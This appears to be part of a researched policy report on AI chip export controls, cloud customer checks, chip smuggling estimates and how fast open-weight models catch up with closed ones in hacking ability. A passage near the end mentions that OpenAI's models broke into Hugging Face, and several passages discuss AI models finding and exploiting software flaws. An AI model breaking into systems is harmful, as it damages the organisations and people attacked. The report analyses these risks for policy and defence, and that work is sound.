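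A patient user can even run a very large model without accelerators. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. At 4 bits each, those take up 16 GB, so a server that can read 200 GB a second from ordinary memory could in theory produce about 12 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Working through a long document or a large program would take much longer, because it requires more calculation.

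Hardware limits therefore matter most for uses that need many chips at once, such as training a leading model, serving millions of people, or running thousands of AI agents to find software flaws. They do little to stop one person who wants to write fraudulent emails, generate abusive images, or ask a few dangerous questions about biology.

### Checking who rents

A few companies own most of the world's accelerators. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A government can require such companies to check their customers, as banks do. They would identify who is paying, who owns the customer's business and who will use the chips, then compare those names with a list of restricted organisations. The government could also forbid them to host certain models.

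Tan suggests starting with companies already on the Entity List and auditing any customer who rents more than a set amount of computing. This might catch a developer training a leading model but would miss most people running an existing one. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, remotely used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200) in an Indonesian data centre. Tan thinks these are enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train one. But at four chips per copy, they could run about 575 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

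Checking every customer would catch more of these users, but determined ones could hide behind shell companies, disguise their location with a VPN or split their work between several data centres. Cloud companies would bear most of the burden, and Tan warns that foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid it. American intelligence agencies might also learn less about what Chinese developers are doing, since US law lets them collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers.

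Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, according to the cloud company Spheron. *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes a milder bill in June that would have let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. The Commerce Department then acted under its existing powers. Its rule of November 16 is meant to block Chinese AI firms and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

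### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Its 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Researchers calculate H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak processing speed by that of an H100.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways and blended the results. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to lawful buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it on the assumption that investigators had found only about a quarter of the trade. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year,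 between about 200 and 12,000. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it arrived at 700,000.

Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the chips on the first list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If some of the missing chips never went to China, the first estimate would fall sharply. The share of smuggling that investigators detect matters even more, and Epoch AI thinks it could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

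Other estimates are similar but not independent of each other. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting sellers. Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though countries sometimes record the same shipment differently.

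Chinese companies have probably rented even more computing power abroad than smugglers have brought in. ChinaTalk estimated about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, by adding up known projects and allowing for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* started from worldwide chip sales, subtracted the chips that nobody could rent, and arrived at about 670,000. Chinese companies seem able to use distant chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of connection delays. Nearly all the traffic during training stays inside the data centre, and Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on chips in Southeast Asia.

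Despite all this leakage, chip controls still limit what China can do at scale. Only about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators use. Blocking nine out of ten chips leaves the country with a tenth as many to use, whereas blocking nine out of ten downloads of a model may achieve nothing.

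The controls do much less to stop a small group. In the smallest case on Epoch AI's list, a college student smuggled six of Nvidia's older A100 chips. If these were the 80 GB version, together they could hold 480 GB, almost enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. Someone in China could also rent smuggled chips from a local company. In 2024, small Chinese providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with $10 in the United States, according to TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*. The controls had clearly not made these chips scarce for people who needed only a few.

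### How the barrier wears down

Even a perfect limit on chips would restrict access to a given ability only temporarily, because open-weight models keep improving and need less and less hardware. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

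AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it used few such networks, and none had active defenders.

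AISI did not test whether open-weight models could match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later results are mixed. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, was six to seven months behind. But the American developer's September finding, cited by the House committees, implies a gap of about five months for building complete attack code. The lag may have stopped shrinking, though these tests measure different skills. The lag also varies by subject. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February in hacking but one from December 2025 in overall ability.

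A single attack is also cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Making 10,000 attempts with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost about $460,000. Hardware costs could hold back an attacker who wants to try thousands of networks, but not one targeting a single hospital.

Abilities take longer to reach home computers. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 per cent on a test of difficult science questions in July 2025. Seven months before, OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, had scored 75 per cent. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models for such tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

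A newer forecast suggests a longer lag. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. Since GLM-5.2 was about as good overall as the leading models of December 2025, that would put home users roughly two years behind. Osman called the forecast conservative, and nobody has yet shown which estimate is more accurate for difficult work.

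Quantisation explains part of the fall in hardware needs. Some hobbyists use about 3 bits per weight instead of the usual 4 to fit models of around 200 billion parameters onto three older gaming cards with 72 GB in total (TokenFeed describes their results). But further savings are limited, because each bit removed reduces quality more than the last, and a model already published in 4 bits can't be compressed much further.

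Improving small models has no such obvious limit. Developers train them on more and better data, often including the answers of larger models. A speaker in another AI Engineer recording judged a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family better than Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, released about a year and a half earlier. At 4 bits per parameter, the Qwen model needs 13.5 GB of memory, compared with about 200 GB for Llama 3. Developers can also improve a model without changing its size. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A rule based on the number of parameters would have treated the two models identically.

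Running costs fall for the same reasons, and also because chips improve and providers compete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on demanding tests had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continued, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year and $100 to $400 in two.

### What a few months are worth

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Companies with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws in their software before criminals get an open-weight model that can find them too. Some already do. Anthropic and OpenAI have given security researchers early access to their strongest hacking models, and developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, disclosed 442 security flaws in three days in July. Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*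 that AI tools probably found many of them.

How much the time is worth depends on how quickly defenders use it. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share still open after *t* months is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

Suppose a large software company halves its unfixed security flaws every month, while a hospital with old equipment takes a year to halve its own. After four months, the company has 6 per cent of its flaws left and the hospital has 79 per cent. After seven months, the figures are about 1 per cent and 67 per cent. Extending the delay from four months to seven helps the hospital only a little, even though the hospital is the easier target.

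The same disagreement came up after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue is right that defenders can share what they learn, but a hospital still has to install the fix.

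Hugging Face's experience is also the best argument that delay harms lawful users. When its staff tried to analyse the break-in with hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence included real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without any sensitive data leaving the company. If a government had kept GLM-5.2 off the market for another six months, Hugging Face would have had to use a worse tool to defend itself.

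Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It recommends that governments drop export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs, and that they keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. Skilled criminals can wait a few months for the next open-weight model or rent chips through a shell company.

These objections apply more strongly to some controls than to others. A ban on a model takes it away from every lawful user, while a customer check only requires some paperwork from an established company. The check is harder for a student or a small foreign laboratory that can't easily prove who it is. Limits on chip sales don't directly stop anyone from using a published model, but they may slow the Chinese developers who publish most of the best ones. That would lengthen the lag for everyone, including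 criminals who could otherwise rent whatever chips they needed. Nobody has measured how many months it would add. Tighter controls could also push China to develop its own chips faster.

It's also unclear how much harm the delay has prevented. Epoch AI's polls showed no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and people may not know about a break-in at a company that holds their data. If these controls do give governments more time, helping hospitals and other slow defenders replace old equipment will do more good than extending the delay by another month.
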